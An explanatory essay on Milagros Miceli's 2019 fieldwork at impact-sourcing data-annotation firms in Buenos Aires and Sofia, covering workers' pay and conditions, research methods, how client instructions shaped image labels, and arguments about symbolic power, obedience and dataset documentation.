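# Milagros Miceli's fieldwork at data-annotation firms in Buenos Aires and Sofia

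## The two firms in 2019 and how they were studied

Milagros Miceli is a sociologist and computer scientist who heads a research group on data, algorithmic systems and ethics at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin. She is also Research Lead at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), according to its page *Milagros Miceli*. In 2019 she spent several weeks inside two companies that label images for machine learning, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. Her dissertation, *Whose Truth?* (Miceli 2022), and a series of papers are based on what she saw there.

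Computer vision systems learn from large sets of images that people have already interpreted. Data annotation means labelling data, such as images, so that engineers can use it to train or test a model. An annotator may type keywords for a photograph, draw a box around a face, or trace the outline of a van and pick "van" from a menu. In semantic segmentation, the annotator assigns every pixel in an image to a class such as road, tree or car. In *Data Annotation for Computer Vision* (2021), a short account for the Lamarr Institute, Miceli and her colleague Martin Schuessler describe all these tasks as making sense of pictures, even when the instructions look technical. Miceli also uses a wider term, data work, which includes collecting, sorting and checking data as well as labelling it.

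Many companies outsource this labour. They can use a crowdsourcing platform, a website that splits a job into small tasks for people working at home and supervises them mostly through software. Or they can hire a business process outsourcing firm (BPO), which runs part of other companies' operations, here data production, and has its own managers and team leaders. BPOs charge much more per piece, as Miceli and Posada (2022) note in *The Data-Production Dispositif* ("dispositif" is Michel Foucault's term for a network of discourses, practices and objects through which power works). Many clients, the companies that order the labels and write the instructions, pay the difference because they expect better data from a specialised firm whose managers they can talk to.

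Both firms Miceli visited do impact sourcing, which means they take on outsourced work and deliberately hire people from poor or vulnerable groups to do it. The aim is to give work to people who have few job opportunities while providing clients with affordable labels, usually at competitive prices.

### Why these firms

Miceli recalled in the Weizenbaum Institute's interview *Data workers* (2024) that six years earlier she had joined a research group that until then had contained only computer scientists. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) asked how annotators make sense of data, what conditions and standards shape their interpretations, and who decides, and at what stage, which classification fits a picture. Much of the existing research on bad labels had looked for the cause in annotators' prejudices and personal readings of an image.

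These questions are easier to study in a firm with a visible chain of command than on a platform, where it is hard to see who is above whom. In an office, a researcher can follow a disputed label from the annotator to the reviewer to the team leader and find the person who settled it. The three researchers also expected tensions over power to be more prominent where the workers came from vulnerable groups, which they acknowledge was a preconception. Access also influenced the choice, since impact-sourcing companies responded most openly to the team's requests.

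Miceli and colleagues chose the firms for their clear hierarchies and the workers for their weak position, which made them rather likely to find orders coming from above. They say their results are limited to impact-sourcing companies, and they interviewed managers of larger firms partly to see whether the two offices were typical. But those firms were in impact sourcing too, so the interviews don't show how the two offices compare with the rest of the industry.

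### The Buenos Aires firm

The papers use pseudonyms for both firms, and these change from one publication to the next. The Buenos Aires firm is "Emérita" in Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2021), *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets*, and "Alamo" in a 2022 publication. The Sofia firm is "Action Data".

In June 2019 the Buenos Aires firm was a medium-sized company with branches in two other Latin American countries. Its office in the city took up a whole floor and had about 200 data workers, most of them young people from slums and very poor neighbourhoods in and around the capital. Miceli and Posada later gave a figure of around 400, but did not say that it referred to that office alone. Besides labelling images, the firm moderated online content and tested software, mainly for large local and regional corporations in fields such as media, oil and technology. It had just begun to look for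 customers in Brazil and beyond, so it had to train its workers in Portuguese and English.

The firm divided its workers into four teams, each with a project manager and several team leaders and tech leaders. Annotators were either "creators", who did the labelling, or "reviewers", who confirmed or corrected it. Quality assurance (QA) analysts, who measured whether the labels matched what the client had asked for, had their own department.

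Recruiters applied the firm's social mission strictly. Natalia, a project manager, told the researchers that if an interview suggested a candidate could find an opportunity elsewhere, the firm preferred to hire someone else. The people it hired got a steady part-time or full-time salary with benefits, which is unusual in an industry that mostly relies on contractors. They worked fixed shifts in the office and could not work from home, because no laptop or other equipment could leave the building.

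The workers in Buenos Aires earned $1.70 an hour, the legal minimum in Argentina at the time. Miceli and colleagues report in the 2021 paper that the workers mostly did four-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, which comes to about 87 hours and less than $150 a month. A full-time month at the same rate would have come to about $340. Both monthly totals are calculations, not figures from the fieldwork. The full-time total assumes 200 hours, the month implied by the official minimum wage, which the national wage council set at 12,500 pesos a month or 62.50 pesos an hour from 1 March 2019. The dollar amounts are approximate, since 62.50 pesos equal $1.70 only at about 37 pesos to the dollar, and a weaker peso would make the wage smaller in dollars.

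Prices in Argentina rose by about 53.8% in 2019, so a wage fixed in pesos would have bought roughly a third less at the end of the year than at the start. The newspaper La Voz de San Justo reported in mid-2019, in *Luego de las PASO, el Gobierno propondrá una suba del sueldo mínimo*, that the minimum wage had risen from 9,500 to 12,500 pesos over twelve months in which prices rose by 55.8%, a real loss of 15.5%. The government meant to propose a further increase of 26 to 30%, according to the same article, which put the official poverty basket for a family at 31,148 pesos. A full-time minimum wage covered 40% of that, and a half-time one 20%.

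Miceli and colleagues write that these salaries left workers far below the poverty line. The figures support this for a worker supporting a family alone, whose salary would have fallen well short of the line. Other annotators may have lived with people who also had work, but the papers give no household incomes, so we can't tell how poor any particular annotator was.

### The Sofia firm

The Sofia firm was much smaller and more loosely organised. Three salaried employees and around 60 freelance contractors handled ten active projects from a small office in the city centre, where people came by to collect a paycheck or instructions for a new job. The firm worked only with visual data, including satellite pictures and photographs of food and medical residue, and most of its clients were in Europe and North America.

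The Sofia firm worked only with refugees and migrants from the Middle East, and favoured women. In her essay *"I hope this isn't for weapons." How Syrian data workers train AI* (2024), Miceli describes Fatma, a 21-year-old from Aleppo whom the firm recruited at the refugee camp in Sofia where she lived with her family. After some training in "digital skills" and English, Fatma labelled images part-time. She also helped her father in the camp's hairdressing salon.

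The firm paid contractors like Fatma per picture, and sometimes per annotation, instead of a salary. Rates varied with the project and its difficulty. Most contractors worked remotely at hours they chose, on their own laptops or ones the firm lent them. Miceli and colleagues describe the firm as committed to fair payment but publish no rates or typical monthly earnings, so the contractors' pay can't be compared with the $1.70 an hour in Buenos Aires.

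### What the workers valued and what they complained about

The annotators in Buenos Aires had a regular salary, but they complained that it was low, that their shifts were fixed and that they could not work remotely. In Sofia, most of those interviewed were content with their pay and flexible hours, but many wanted more stability, meaning another project after the current one and a reliable income.

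Miceli and Posada report that all the workers they interviewed in Buenos Aires were satisfied with the job despite the complaints, because the firm offered better conditions than any they had had before. Several were proud of having a desk job, which had a different status from the cleaning and construction work their families had done informally for generations. Nati started as an annotator when she and her mother, a cleaner, were both out of work, and later became a QA analyst. "Now I have a desk, a future, and I feel appreciated," she said.

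The workers' satisfaction partly reflects their alternatives. Miceli and Posada cite a November 2020 government report in which unemployment was 10% and 35% of employed people had undeclared jobs, without protection or benefits. A legal contract at the minimum wage is better than either. The lack of good alternatives also helps explain why workers might hesitate to dispute an instruction, although by 2019 some at the firm were already bargaining with management over their conditions.

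### Observation, interviews and coding

Getting access to the Buenos Aires firm took several months of e-mail inquiries, then a meeting with management and a signed non-disclosure agreement. The researcher on site could then shadow workers and sit in on briefings, team meetings, client meetings and QA analyses. At both firms, the researcher's involvement ranged from watching to taking part. In Sofia, Miceli tried segmenting satellite images herself. She found it extremely challenging and hard on the eyes and hands, and found that it required knowing what vegetation and vehicles look like in a given region.

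Miceli's publications give different months for the visit to Sofia, though the difference does not affect the findings. The 2020 and 2021 papers, which she wrote with co-authors, both date it to July 2019. Her 2024 essay opens with her meeting Fatma there in June, and the edited version, *‘I hope this isn’t for weapons’* (Miceli 2025), keeps that month. July is more likely, because the papers are closer to the events and the observations in Buenos Aires ran through May and June.

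The 2020 paper draws on 24 interviews as well as the observations. The team interviewed six people at the Buenos Aires firm, from annotators up to the founder, and eleven at the Sofia firm. While in Sofia, the researchers became curious about how a client's wishes turn into tasks and quality standards, so they also interviewed four managers at larger annotation companies in Iraq, Kenya and India, two of them jointly, and four employees of a computer vision company in Berlin. The Berlin company orders labelled images for its own product, but it was not a client of either firm. The 2020 study therefore has no interview with anyone who wrote the instructions that the observed annotators were following.

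Miceli and colleagues report in the 2021 paper that none of the people interviewed in depth at the two firms had any education in a technical field. The interviewees were between 21 and 40 years old, most were women, and the interviews lasted 65 minutes on average. The interview counts differ somewhat between papers. For instance, Miceli and Posada list ten data workers from the Buenos Aires firm, more than the whole Buenos Aires sample of 2020.

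The team analysed the material using constructivist grounded theory. In grounded theory, the researcher starts without a hypothesis to test and builds an explanation from the material, alternating between collecting and analysing. The constructivist version adds that the researcher's own dealings with the people in the field help to form the explanation. The team did start with a few loose notions, among them "subjectivity", "quality assurance" and "company's structure", which the observer used to decide where to look first.

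The coding went in three steps:

- In open coding the researchers went through transcripts, field notes and documents such as client instructions and attached short descriptive codes to what they found. They ended with 28, for example "briefing", "struggle over meaning" and "closeness to management".
- In axial coding they looked for links between the codes and grouped them into seven categories, one of which was "classification as power exercise" and another "personal situation". Then they coded the material again with the new set.
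- In selective coding they combined several categories into one core phenomenon, "imposition of meaning", and arranged the others around it as its causes, context and consequences.

Miceli and colleagues acknowledge that the last step is a choice. Another researcher could have put "impact on lives" at the centre of the same 28 codes and written a paper about jobs for refugees. The coding shows how the team got from their notes to their argument about symbolic power, Pierre Bourdieu's term for the authority to impose meanings that others accept as natural, but it does not measure how often meanings were imposed.

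### Limits of access and language

Both firms required a non-disclosure agreement. The Buenos Aires agreement mostly protects clients' identities and the details of their models. One client of the Sofia firm asked the researchers not to publish its exact labels and commands. An outside reader therefore cannot trace a label from either firm to a product on the market.

Language caused more trouble, but only in Sofia. The Buenos Aires interviews were in Spanish, everyone's mother tongue, and the team coded them without translating. The Sofia interviews were in English. The founder, who spoke impeccable English, had proposed the interviewees and assured the researchers that their English was similar, but most of the annotators had low to medium proficiency. They understood enough to do their work, which probably explains the misunderstanding, but they could not tell their stories easily, and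 many simplified what they meant or could not answer in depth. Another informant translated for one annotator throughout. The researchers improvised by asking simpler questions and holding walk-through interviews, in which workers showed on screen what they did.

That was a sensible fix for questions about procedure. It helps less with what people thought about the work, because the views of the founder and an English-speaking intern are recorded far more fully than those of the annotators. The employer helped choose the interviewees, which also calls for some caution about how content they were with their pay. When an annotator with little English calls a label "easy", it is hard to know how much more that person would have said in Arabic.

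## How labels were decided: three projects and the 2020 argument

Annotators at both firms rarely chose their own categories. Clients normally sent the categories with instructions, and the firm had to get everyone to apply them the same way. In their 2020 paper, Miceli and colleagues describe three projects in detail. The two in Sofia follow this pattern. In the third, in Buenos Aires, the client left the categories open, and the workers' reaction reveals much about how they normally worked.

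### Damaged cars in Sofia

A Spanish client sent the Sofia firm several collections of photographs of damaged cars. Eva, the firm's founder, dealt with clients and did the final quality control. She believed the client was building an app for insurance or car rental customers to report damage, but she was not certain. Ali chose the annotators for the project, briefed them and reviewed their pictures every day, but he did not know what the labels were for. He told the researchers he didn't ask, because the instructions normally contained everything the team needed.

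The client had sent a PDF with step-by-step instructions and example pictures, and had built its own platform for the task. For each picture, the annotator picked the damaged part (a door, a tyre, the hood) from a sidebar, drew a polygon around the damage, and then chose the type and severity of the damage. Drawing was slow, and Ali paid special attention to the outlines.

Five annotators who otherwise worked remotely came to the office for the start of the project. Eva explained the instructions in English, and Ali translated them into Arabic for those who needed it. Then everyone tried the task while Ali walked around, answering questions and remarking on how easy it was. Afterwards, they sent him questions over Slack. He called the annotators back to the office for a few hours if he was unhappy with the polygons or if they were labelling inconsistently.

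Eva called these sessions "alignment meetings". She thought bad labels came from people understanding the requirements differently, for example about where a scratch runs or how serious it is, and seldom from laziness. In her view, the firm therefore had to invest in "the standardization of everyone's understanding".

Such meetings make labels consistent, but not necessarily correct. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) distinguish reliability (whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated) from validity (whether it captures what it should). Annotators can agree because they have all misread the instructions in the same way. In Sofia, several of them knew the client's PDF mainly through Ali's translation. If he had misunderstood a point, an alignment meeting would have spread the mistake, and only Eva or the client could have caught it.

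An apparent slip in the 2020 paper makes it hard to say exactly how many workers knew what their labels were for. Miceli and colleagues write that no annotator they spoke to "in S1", their code for the Buenos Aires firm, connected the labelling with machine learning or AI, apart from Eva. They probably meant Sofia, because Eva ran the Sofia firm and the sentence comes in the middle of the account of the car project. Just before it, they also write that such unawareness was very common in Sofia and less so in Buenos Aires.

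### Vehicles at a petrol station in Buenos Aires

A large local corporation gave the same trial job to several annotation firms and planned to sign a contract with the best one. Workers at the Buenos Aires firm had to watch footage of a petrol station, count the vehicles that drove in and sort them by type. The corporation did not specify the types, so the workers had to devise logical, mutually exclusive categories.

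Three annotators, a reviewer, a team leader and a QA analyst began work on the first video, which was an hour long. They started by counting everything, but after a few minutes some of them had lost track. The team leader suggested settling the categories first, so that each annotator could count only one. They quickly agreed on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans. As they counted, annotators proposed adding pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks, and the team leader and the QA analyst approved these too. It was unclear, however, whether an SUV should count as a car, and whether ambulances and police cars needed their own categories.

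The answers affect the count. If a list has both "trucks" and "semi-trucks", the categories overlap unless somebody narrows the meaning of "truck". With one person per category, an SUV could be counted twice or not at all, depending on what the person counting cars considered a car. Nati, the QA analyst, saw that with only one annotator per class and too few reviewers, nobody could check the counts for accuracy. The client would not pay for cross-checks.

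Several people on the team worried that they did not know what the client expected. Elisabeth, the reviewer, said they weren't used to this kind of ambiguity. She remembered an earlier project in which she had been sure of her reading of the instructions until the client rejected the work, and she had concluded that "I had been wrong all along". Nati said the team tried to guess what the client would value most. She also saw an opportunity for her department, because a client that received useful QA figures would probably buy more hours.

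The workers were free to classify the data as they saw fit, but they tried to predict how the client would classify it. Miceli and colleagues conclude that "what would the client want?" had replaced "what is contained in this data?" The setting explains some of this, since the firm was competing for a contract and any team in that position has reason to think about the customer. A job with open categories and no contract at stake would have been a better test of how strong the habit was.

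### Faces in Sofia

The photographs in the third project looked like they came from somebody's phone: selfies, a couple, a child holding a cat, what seemed to be a family. A local computer vision company had ordered the labels, and Eva said they were for a facial recognition model for mobile phones. She did not know where the pictures came from or whether the people in them knew the pictures were being used this way.

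Three annotators did the work, including Ali, who also managed it. The client sent instructions in a short e-mail. Annotators had to draw a box around every face, label each face from the options below, and add five keywords of their own to each picture.

| Attribute | Labels the client allowed |
|---|---|
| Sex | male; female |
| Age | baby (0–2); boy or girl (2–16); man or woman (16–65); old man or old woman (65+) |
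| Ethnicity | Caucasian; Chinese; Indian; Japanese; Korean; Latino; Afroamerican |

Miceli and colleagues print these instructions but do not discuss them item by item. The analysis below is based on the printed text and is not a finding from the fieldwork.

The age bands overlap at 2, 16 and 65. A two-year-old girl is both a "baby" and a "girl", and a 65-year-old man also fits two bands. The client could easily have fixed this. A bigger problem is that a photograph does not show a person's date of birth. Harvey and colleagues would call the overlap "ambiguity", because the instructions lack information, and the unknown age "impossibility", because the picture lacks it. Better instructions would have removed the ambiguity, but many of the labels near a boundary would still have been guesses, which a model's developers would then have treated as ground truth.

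The ethnic labels combine three East Asian nationalities with much broader groups, and "Afroamerican" leaves no obvious place for a Nigerian. No label names Middle Eastern people, although most of the firm's labellers came from the Middle East. Perhaps the client meant "Caucasian" to include them, but the e-mail doesn't define the term. It also has no "other", "mixed" or "cannot tell" option, so an annotator who saw a Syrian face had to choose one of the seven labels.

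The annotators still called the task easy. The researcher found the labels far from straightforward and kept asking how the annotators could tell, which surprised Ali. "It's not difficult, it's easy!" he said, and pointed to the e-mail. He zoomed in on the skin around a person's eyes to show how he recognised someone over 65. Nobody on the project had come to him with questions, and the annotator who wrote the keywords found most of them "pretty obvious".

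The lack of questions doesn't show that the labels were good. Three people can follow three different unspoken rules for who looks "Latino" and not notice unless somebody compares their work. Ali gave the adult age band as 15 to 65, but the e-mail said it started at 16. This was a small slip, made in a foreign language, but it shows that a person can find instructions clear and still get them wrong.

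The firm's management had more doubts. Eva called this one of the firm's most controversial projects and thought it important to raise moral questions about such work, but she expected clients not to spend time or money on them. When the team was unsure of a label, it asked the client and usually did as the client said. Anna, an intern who was assessing the firm's social impact, suspected that clients preferred an outsourcing company that didn't ask too many questions. She also held the firm partly responsible. She said that staff lacked the vocabulary to explain categories such as race and gender across languages, and that she had never heard any of the refugees ask about them.

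### The chain of review and the four findings

Elisabeth explained how the Buenos Aires firm settled a doubt about a label. The annotator asked the reviewer. If the reviewer couldn't answer, she asked the team leader, who might pass the question to QA. QA could then take it to a contact person at the client's company, which had the final say. The route in Sofia was shorter, from the annotator to Ali, then to Eva, then to the client. At both firms, workers asked someone above them more often than they settled a label among themselves.

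Miceli and colleagues drew four general findings from the projects and interviews. The first was that guidelines, briefings and QA all served to standardize how annotators interpreted pictures, to fit what the client's product required. People at both firms, and the managers interviewed at larger ones, told the researchers in different words that quality means doing what the client expects.

The researchers use "layering" to mean that several ranks of people have a say in a label, with higher ranks having more pay, status and authority. The layers can extend beyond the firm. Some clients hire consultants to evaluate the annotation company, and some annotation companies subcontract part of a large job. Nobody records who decided what, so it is hard to hold anyone responsible for a harmful label.

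The focus on profit showed mainly in the deadlines, which several annotators, especially in Sofia, found hard to meet. The faster they had to work, the more they relied on clear instructions. Checking labels for bias costs money that clients can't or won't spend, but Miceli and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean the clients intend harm.

The remaining finding, naturalization, is that annotators mostly did not feel that any of this was imposed on them. The interviews contain many remarks that the labels are self-evident and the work straightforward. *Biased Priorities, Biased Outcomes* (Kazimzade and Miceli, 2020), a one-page abstract from the same fieldwork, had listed the companies' priorities as profit, standardization and opacity, but not naturalization. Opacity here means that corporate confidentiality keeps clients' criteria hidden. Naturalization is harder to establish than the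 other findings because it concerns what people believed as well as what they did.

Annotation work has also been closely measured outside these two offices. In *Making Data Work Count*, Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues observed two outsourcing centres in India where managers quantified everything from tasks and working time to quality and workers' performance. This supports the point about standardization, but it doesn't show whether the workers there took the labels for granted.

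### The argument about symbolic power

Miceli and colleagues argue from these findings to a claim about bias in data. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Clients fix the categories, since they know what product they want and they pay for the labels.
2. Annotation firms define quality as meeting the client's expectations, and they brief, review and correct their annotators accordingly.
3. Annotators accept the labels as self-evident, and they accept that managers and clients know best.
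4. Therefore the prejudices of individual annotators cannot, on their own, explain bias in the data.

They interpret this through Bourdieu's concept of symbolic power. Bourdieu calls a classification arbitrary if no natural principle dictates it and people in a dominant position have chosen it at their own discretion, in line with their interests. The client in the face project may have had a sound commercial reason to separate Japanese from Korean faces but not Syrian from Norwegian ones. Its list would still be arbitrary in this sense, because a company with other customers might have drawn up a different one.

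According to Bourdieu, an imposed classification works when people accept the authority behind it as legitimate and do not see the classification as somebody's choice. Miceli and colleagues saw both at the two firms and call this a twofold naturalization, of the labels and of the client's authority.

People have to choose categories even where nobody is giving orders. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, describe a project that trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, with 74% accuracy. The investigators then assigned the same pixels to five broader classes and reached 92%. Which set of classes is right depends on what the map is for. This discretion is unavoidable, so the distinctive claim in the 2020 paper is about who exercises it and how people lower in the hierarchy fail to notice.

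The conclusion in step 4 does not depend on that last part. If the client allows seven ethnic labels, even an unprejudiced annotator cannot enter an eighth, so the dataset will lack it. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) reports a similar result for crowdsourced language data, where biases that annotators exhibit start in the instructions that dataset creators write. Bourdieu is needed to answer the separate question of why nobody at the firms objected.

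The 2020 paper claims that power relations are "as problematic as" individual subjectivities. In a 2021 article for the Lamarr Institute, Miceli and Schuessler made the stronger claim that power differentials shape datasets "much more than annotators' subjectivities". The 2020 study didn't compare any labels, so it can't show which effect is larger. Showing that would require giving the same pictures to similar annotators under different management, and to different annotators under the same management, then comparing the labels.

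Later fieldwork attributes a larger role to annotators. Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025), in *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, interviewed and observed freelancers and BPO employees and found that the workers' perspectives on identity influenced how they collected and labelled data. Social biases resulted when client instructions did not explicitly address those perspectives. The face project fits this description, since the client chose the seven ethnic groups and the annotators decided who belonged to each. Studies disagree on how much an annotator's background matters in general. The literature review in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) lists some that found significant correlations between demographic features and labels, and others that found hardly any difference, especially for gender.

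### Why the workers went along

A team that labels thousands of pictures needs common rules, and following them may be just coordination. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) defend "prescriptive" annotation, in which annotators set aside their own views and apply one belief set out in the guidelines. A social media company, for example, needs labels that follow its content policy. They add that written guidelines make the belief visible, so others can challenge it. That advantage is lost when a client keeps its labels secret, as the client in the car project did.

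Röttger and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 60 annotators, randomly divided into three groups of 20, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The group that gave its personal opinion scored 0.20, the group with only a short definition of hate speech scored 0.15, and the group with detailed guidelines scored 0.78.

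This supports Miceli and colleagues in one respect, because it shows how much the people who write detailed guidelines can determine the labels. But it also suggests that short instructions leave annotators to rely on their own views, and the e-mail about the faces was very short. The comparison is loose because judging faces differs from judging tweets. Still, the annotators' own ideas may have had the most influence in the project where the labels seem most imposed on them.

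Miceli and colleagues largely accept the point about coordination. They write that standardization is not fundamentally harmful but becomes dangerous when profit alone guides it. They also report that workers found the job easier with clear instructions, a simple platform and fewer classes, and that the hierarchy both oriented and limited them.

What the workers believed remains in dispute. If they followed the client's labels as a convention, the way drivers keep to the right, they were coordinating, and Bourdieu's idea of misrecognition does not describe them. Nati clearly knew that she was guessing at a customer's wishes. Miceli and colleagues also report the view that "the one who is paying" has the right to decide even when the labels go against a worker's values. Someone who holds that view has noticed the imposition and accepted it. Ali, who could not see why anyone would find the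 face labels difficult, is a better example of naturalization.

Some workers may have kept their doubts to themselves. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, describes annotators, particularly in the Global South, who suppress their own judgement and guess what the requester wants because they fear they won't be paid. That could apply more to the Sofia contractors, who were paid per picture, than to the salaried staff in Buenos Aires. In 2022 Miceli and Posada also cited economic dependence as an explanation for obedience. An observer can't tell from an annotator's silence whether they find a label natural or are afraid to question it.

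The published material gives little basis for deciding between these explanations. The researchers picked the three projects because these were particularly relevant to their questions, and the Sofia firm alone had ten projects running. Their coding scheme shows that they also encountered moments of subversion by labellers, coded under "struggle over meaning", and democratic decisions about what to call things, coded as "team agreement". But the three accounts include no act of subversion, and without counts a reader can't judge how rare such moments were.

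The language problem makes this harder in Sofia. The researchers needed a code, "misunderstanding", for answers that showed the person had not understood a question about bias. "It's easy" may be all that an annotator with limited English could say about a complicated judgement. The Buenos Aires interviews were in everyone's first language, which makes Elisabeth's story stronger evidence of naturalization than Ali's. After the client rejected her work, she said that she had been wrong, rather than that the client had wanted something different. But at a firm where quality means doing what the client expects, saying she was wrong could also mean only that the client was displeased.

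## Obedience, bargaining and documentation: the papers of 2021 and 2022

Miceli resumed her fieldwork at the Buenos Aires firm online in August 2020, during the pandemic, and continued until February 2021. Over roughly the same period, she and Julian Posada, then at the University of Toronto, studied three crowdsourcing platforms that recruit workers in Venezuela. Miceli and Posada compared the firm with the platforms in their 2022 paper on the data-production dispositif, using 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews, 41 of them with data workers.

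Most of the evidence about workers in that paper comes from Venezuela. The ten workers at the firm were interviewed in person before the pandemic, so they describe conditions in 2019. The platform workers were interviewed in 2020 and 2021, when many had lost other sources of income and inflation in Venezuela averaged 3,000% a year. Miceli and Posada don't say how many instruction documents came from each site.

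Miceli and Posada put the firm's workforce at about 400, while the 2020 paper puts it at about 200. In *Documenting Data Production Processes*, Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2022) explain that the larger figure covers offices in three countries and the smaller one only Buenos Aires. They also put the 2019 wage at $1.50 an hour instead of $1.70, probably because they converted the same peso wage at a different exchange rate.

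### The three parts of the dispositif

Miceli and Posada study data work as a dispositif, Foucault's term for a network through which power works. They use a scheme by Siegfried Jäger and Florentine Maier that divides a dispositif into three parts: what people say and write, what they do, and the objects they use. In data work, these are the clients' instructions, the daily dealings between workers, managers and clients, and the software and documents. Miceli and Posada argue that the dispositif needs all three. For example, a list of racial labels becomes data only when somebody needs the job enough to apply the labels and has a tool for doing so.

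The harshest instructions came from the platforms, where clients threatened to ban workers and withhold their pay if their answers were not "accurate", meaning the same as the client's own. One task offered the labels "male", "female" and "other", but reserved "other" for pictures without a face. Another client wanted street scenes labelled and had to update the instructions to cover people lying on benches or on the ground.

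The Buenos Aires firm was milder, and its managers passed on instructions without written threats. They also co-wrote the instructions for their largest client. But clients' preferences still mattered when the categories were open. In what appears to be the vehicle-counting trial of 2019, the client wanted labels in "neutral Spanish", without Argentine idioms, and workers and managers argued about which vehicle names it would consider neutral.

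### The identity documents

The largest client, a regional e-commerce corporation, wanted a model that could detect fake identity documents. The firm's workers made the pictures of real and fake documents needed to train it. They photographed their own identity cards and those of family members, then edited some of the pictures to change a name, an address or a portrait. Afterwards they labelled each card as authentic or fake, marked any altered part and recorded the kind of alteration.

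The workers used a special interface with extra security measures, and each signed a consent form. One manager told Miceli and Posada that the request had caused unease and raised questions. The managers then had to "convince" the workers that nobody would use the cards for a crime, while revealing little about the client's plans because of a non-disclosure agreement.

This makes the consent rather weak. Workers agreed, at their employer's request, to a use that their managers could not fully describe. Miceli and Posada mention no form for the relatives. They also don't report whether anybody refused or what happened to workers who did, which would have been good evidence of how free the workers were to say no.

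The managers had little freedom themselves. The same corporation ordered 90% of the firm's projects, according to Miceli and colleagues, so refusing its requests could have put the whole business at risk.

### Menus and scores

In most annotation software, workers choose labels from a drop-down menu and cannot add any. Some commercial tools let the project owner, usually the client or a manager, allow workers to add labels. During the fieldwork at the firm, workers helped create the categories in only one project.

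The firm also measured its workers closely and used its metrics as a selling point. Noah, who worked on a labelling team, said in 2019 that his project had three measures of individual performance and was about to add another. A project manager told Miceli and colleagues that the QA department turned these figures into a "scoreboard" that everyone in the company could see. Nati, the former annotator, said in an interview for the 2021 paper that the firm recorded who had made a mistake even if the team corrected it before the client noticed.

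Miceli and Posada add that managers sometimes showed workers' scores to clients. Since the firm defined quality as meeting the client's expectations, a worker who deliberately departed from an instruction would have looked the same in these scores as a careless one.

Workers' concerns, however, hardly ever reached clients, because they had to pass through team leaders and managers. Miceli and Posada give few examples. Questions about which label to use could go all the way to the client, though, as Elisabeth had explained in 2019. The worries about the identity cards seem to have stopped with the managers, whose task was to overcome them.

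### What the workers won

Workers at the firm were permanent staff, not contractors, because they had organised to demand a fixed salary and benefits. Elisabeth said in 2019 that they were negotiating for a better healthcare plan and the option to work from home. In 2020 the firm let data workers work remotely, probably in part because of the pandemic. Managers and all the other departments could already do so for at least part of the week. Miceli and Posada don't report the outcome of the healthcare negotiations.

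All these demands were about employment conditions. The paper describes no collective demand to change a label or turn down a client. Workers in Venezuela also helped each other through Facebook and WhatsApp groups, where they warned of faulty tasks and shared guides in Spanish. But the guides helped workers give the answers the platform's algorithm would accept, so they probably made the labels more uniform.

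Miceli and Posada conclude that poverty and dependence leave workers "with no other option but to obey". Their evidence is much stronger for Venezuela than for Buenos Aires. Olivia, a Venezuelan platform worker with diabetes, paid for her own insulin and could not risk catching Covid-19 or losing her account. Juan lost his earnings when a platform banned him without explanation. The workers in Buenos Aires had a regular salary and had won concessions from their employer, and all those interviewed preferred the job to their earlier ones.

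The workers could still be dependent on the firm, since it deliberately hired people with few alternatives, and most would have had trouble finding another desk job.

### Belief or dependence

The 2020 paper attributed compliance mainly to workers' belief in the client's labels and authority. Miceli and Posada put more weight on the fact that workers could not afford to refuse.

The second paper does not replace the first explanation, however. Most workers at the Buenos Aires firm told Miceli and Posada that if they were unsure of an instruction, they would follow the client's interpretation because it usually "makes more sense". They said the client knew what the system was for and how it would be sold. A worker could reasonably believe this without being afraid. Miceli and Posada also write that instructions often made no sense to workers, who followed them anyway.

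Miceli's dissertation combines the two explanations. She writes that narrow instructions, precarious work and economic crises keep workers obedient, and that clients can impose their preferred "truth values" on data as long as they can pay people to do so. The resulting ground-truth data contains arbitrary classifications that have come to seem natural.

The two explanations call for different remedies. Workers who believe the client knows best may need more information about the product and the people it affects. Workers who can't afford to refuse need better pay or more secure jobs, and may already know what is wrong with the labels.

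The finished labels cannot show whether workers believed in the client's categories or only complied, since a convinced worker and a frightened one will choose the same item from a menu. Researchers could test this by asking workers to label the same pictures again, anonymously and with their pay guaranteed, using any categories they liked. Workers who had believed in the client's labels should mostly choose them again, while many who had only been complying should choose something else.

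Another test would be to follow the same people as their jobs became more secure. If dependence was keeping them quiet, they should raise more objections once they had a permanent contract or another job offer. The change to permanent staff status in Buenos Aires could have been such a test, but the papers contain no count of objections before and after it. Comparing the firm with the Venezuelan platforms is a poor substitute, because pay, contracts, supervision, software and the wider economy all differ.

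### From a checklist to a record of decisions

The papers also propose documenting how decisions about labels were made, so that those decisions can be challenged even when workers do not object. In 2020, Miceli and colleagues had asked who decided what each label meant. The 2021 paper on documentation is about how that information could accompany a dataset.

Several forms for documenting datasets already existed. The best known, *Datasheets for Datasets* by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, is a list of questions, such as who created a dataset and whether it identifies groups by race, age or gender. Miceli and colleagues found this useful but insufficient, because a datasheet can disclose that a dataset has racial categories without giving the reasons for choosing them. They compared six documentation schemes. Five covered the dataset's composition, but only one covered the hierarchies among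 the people who produced it, only one covered the procedures for settling disagreements, and only one covered the reasons for the labels.

They drew on thirty interviews, including some with computer vision practitioners in Germany, Spain and the United States, and identified four obstacles:

- Many people at different companies help to make a dataset, and the client usually decides what to document and whether to pay for it. Clients also keep information confidential. Anna, the intern in Sofia, had never heard of one asking for more transparency.
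- Companies document for different purposes. A record can preserve knowledge for new staff or prove to a client that the firm followed orders, but it can also be used to monitor workers.
- Documentation takes time. Nati gave the example of a client who buys eighty hours of work on a short project. If the team spends twenty of them on documentation, a quarter of the budget is gone.
- The people who need a document may be unable to find or understand it. The Buenos Aires firm had the same information in several places, and many workers at the Sofia firm had trouble with English.

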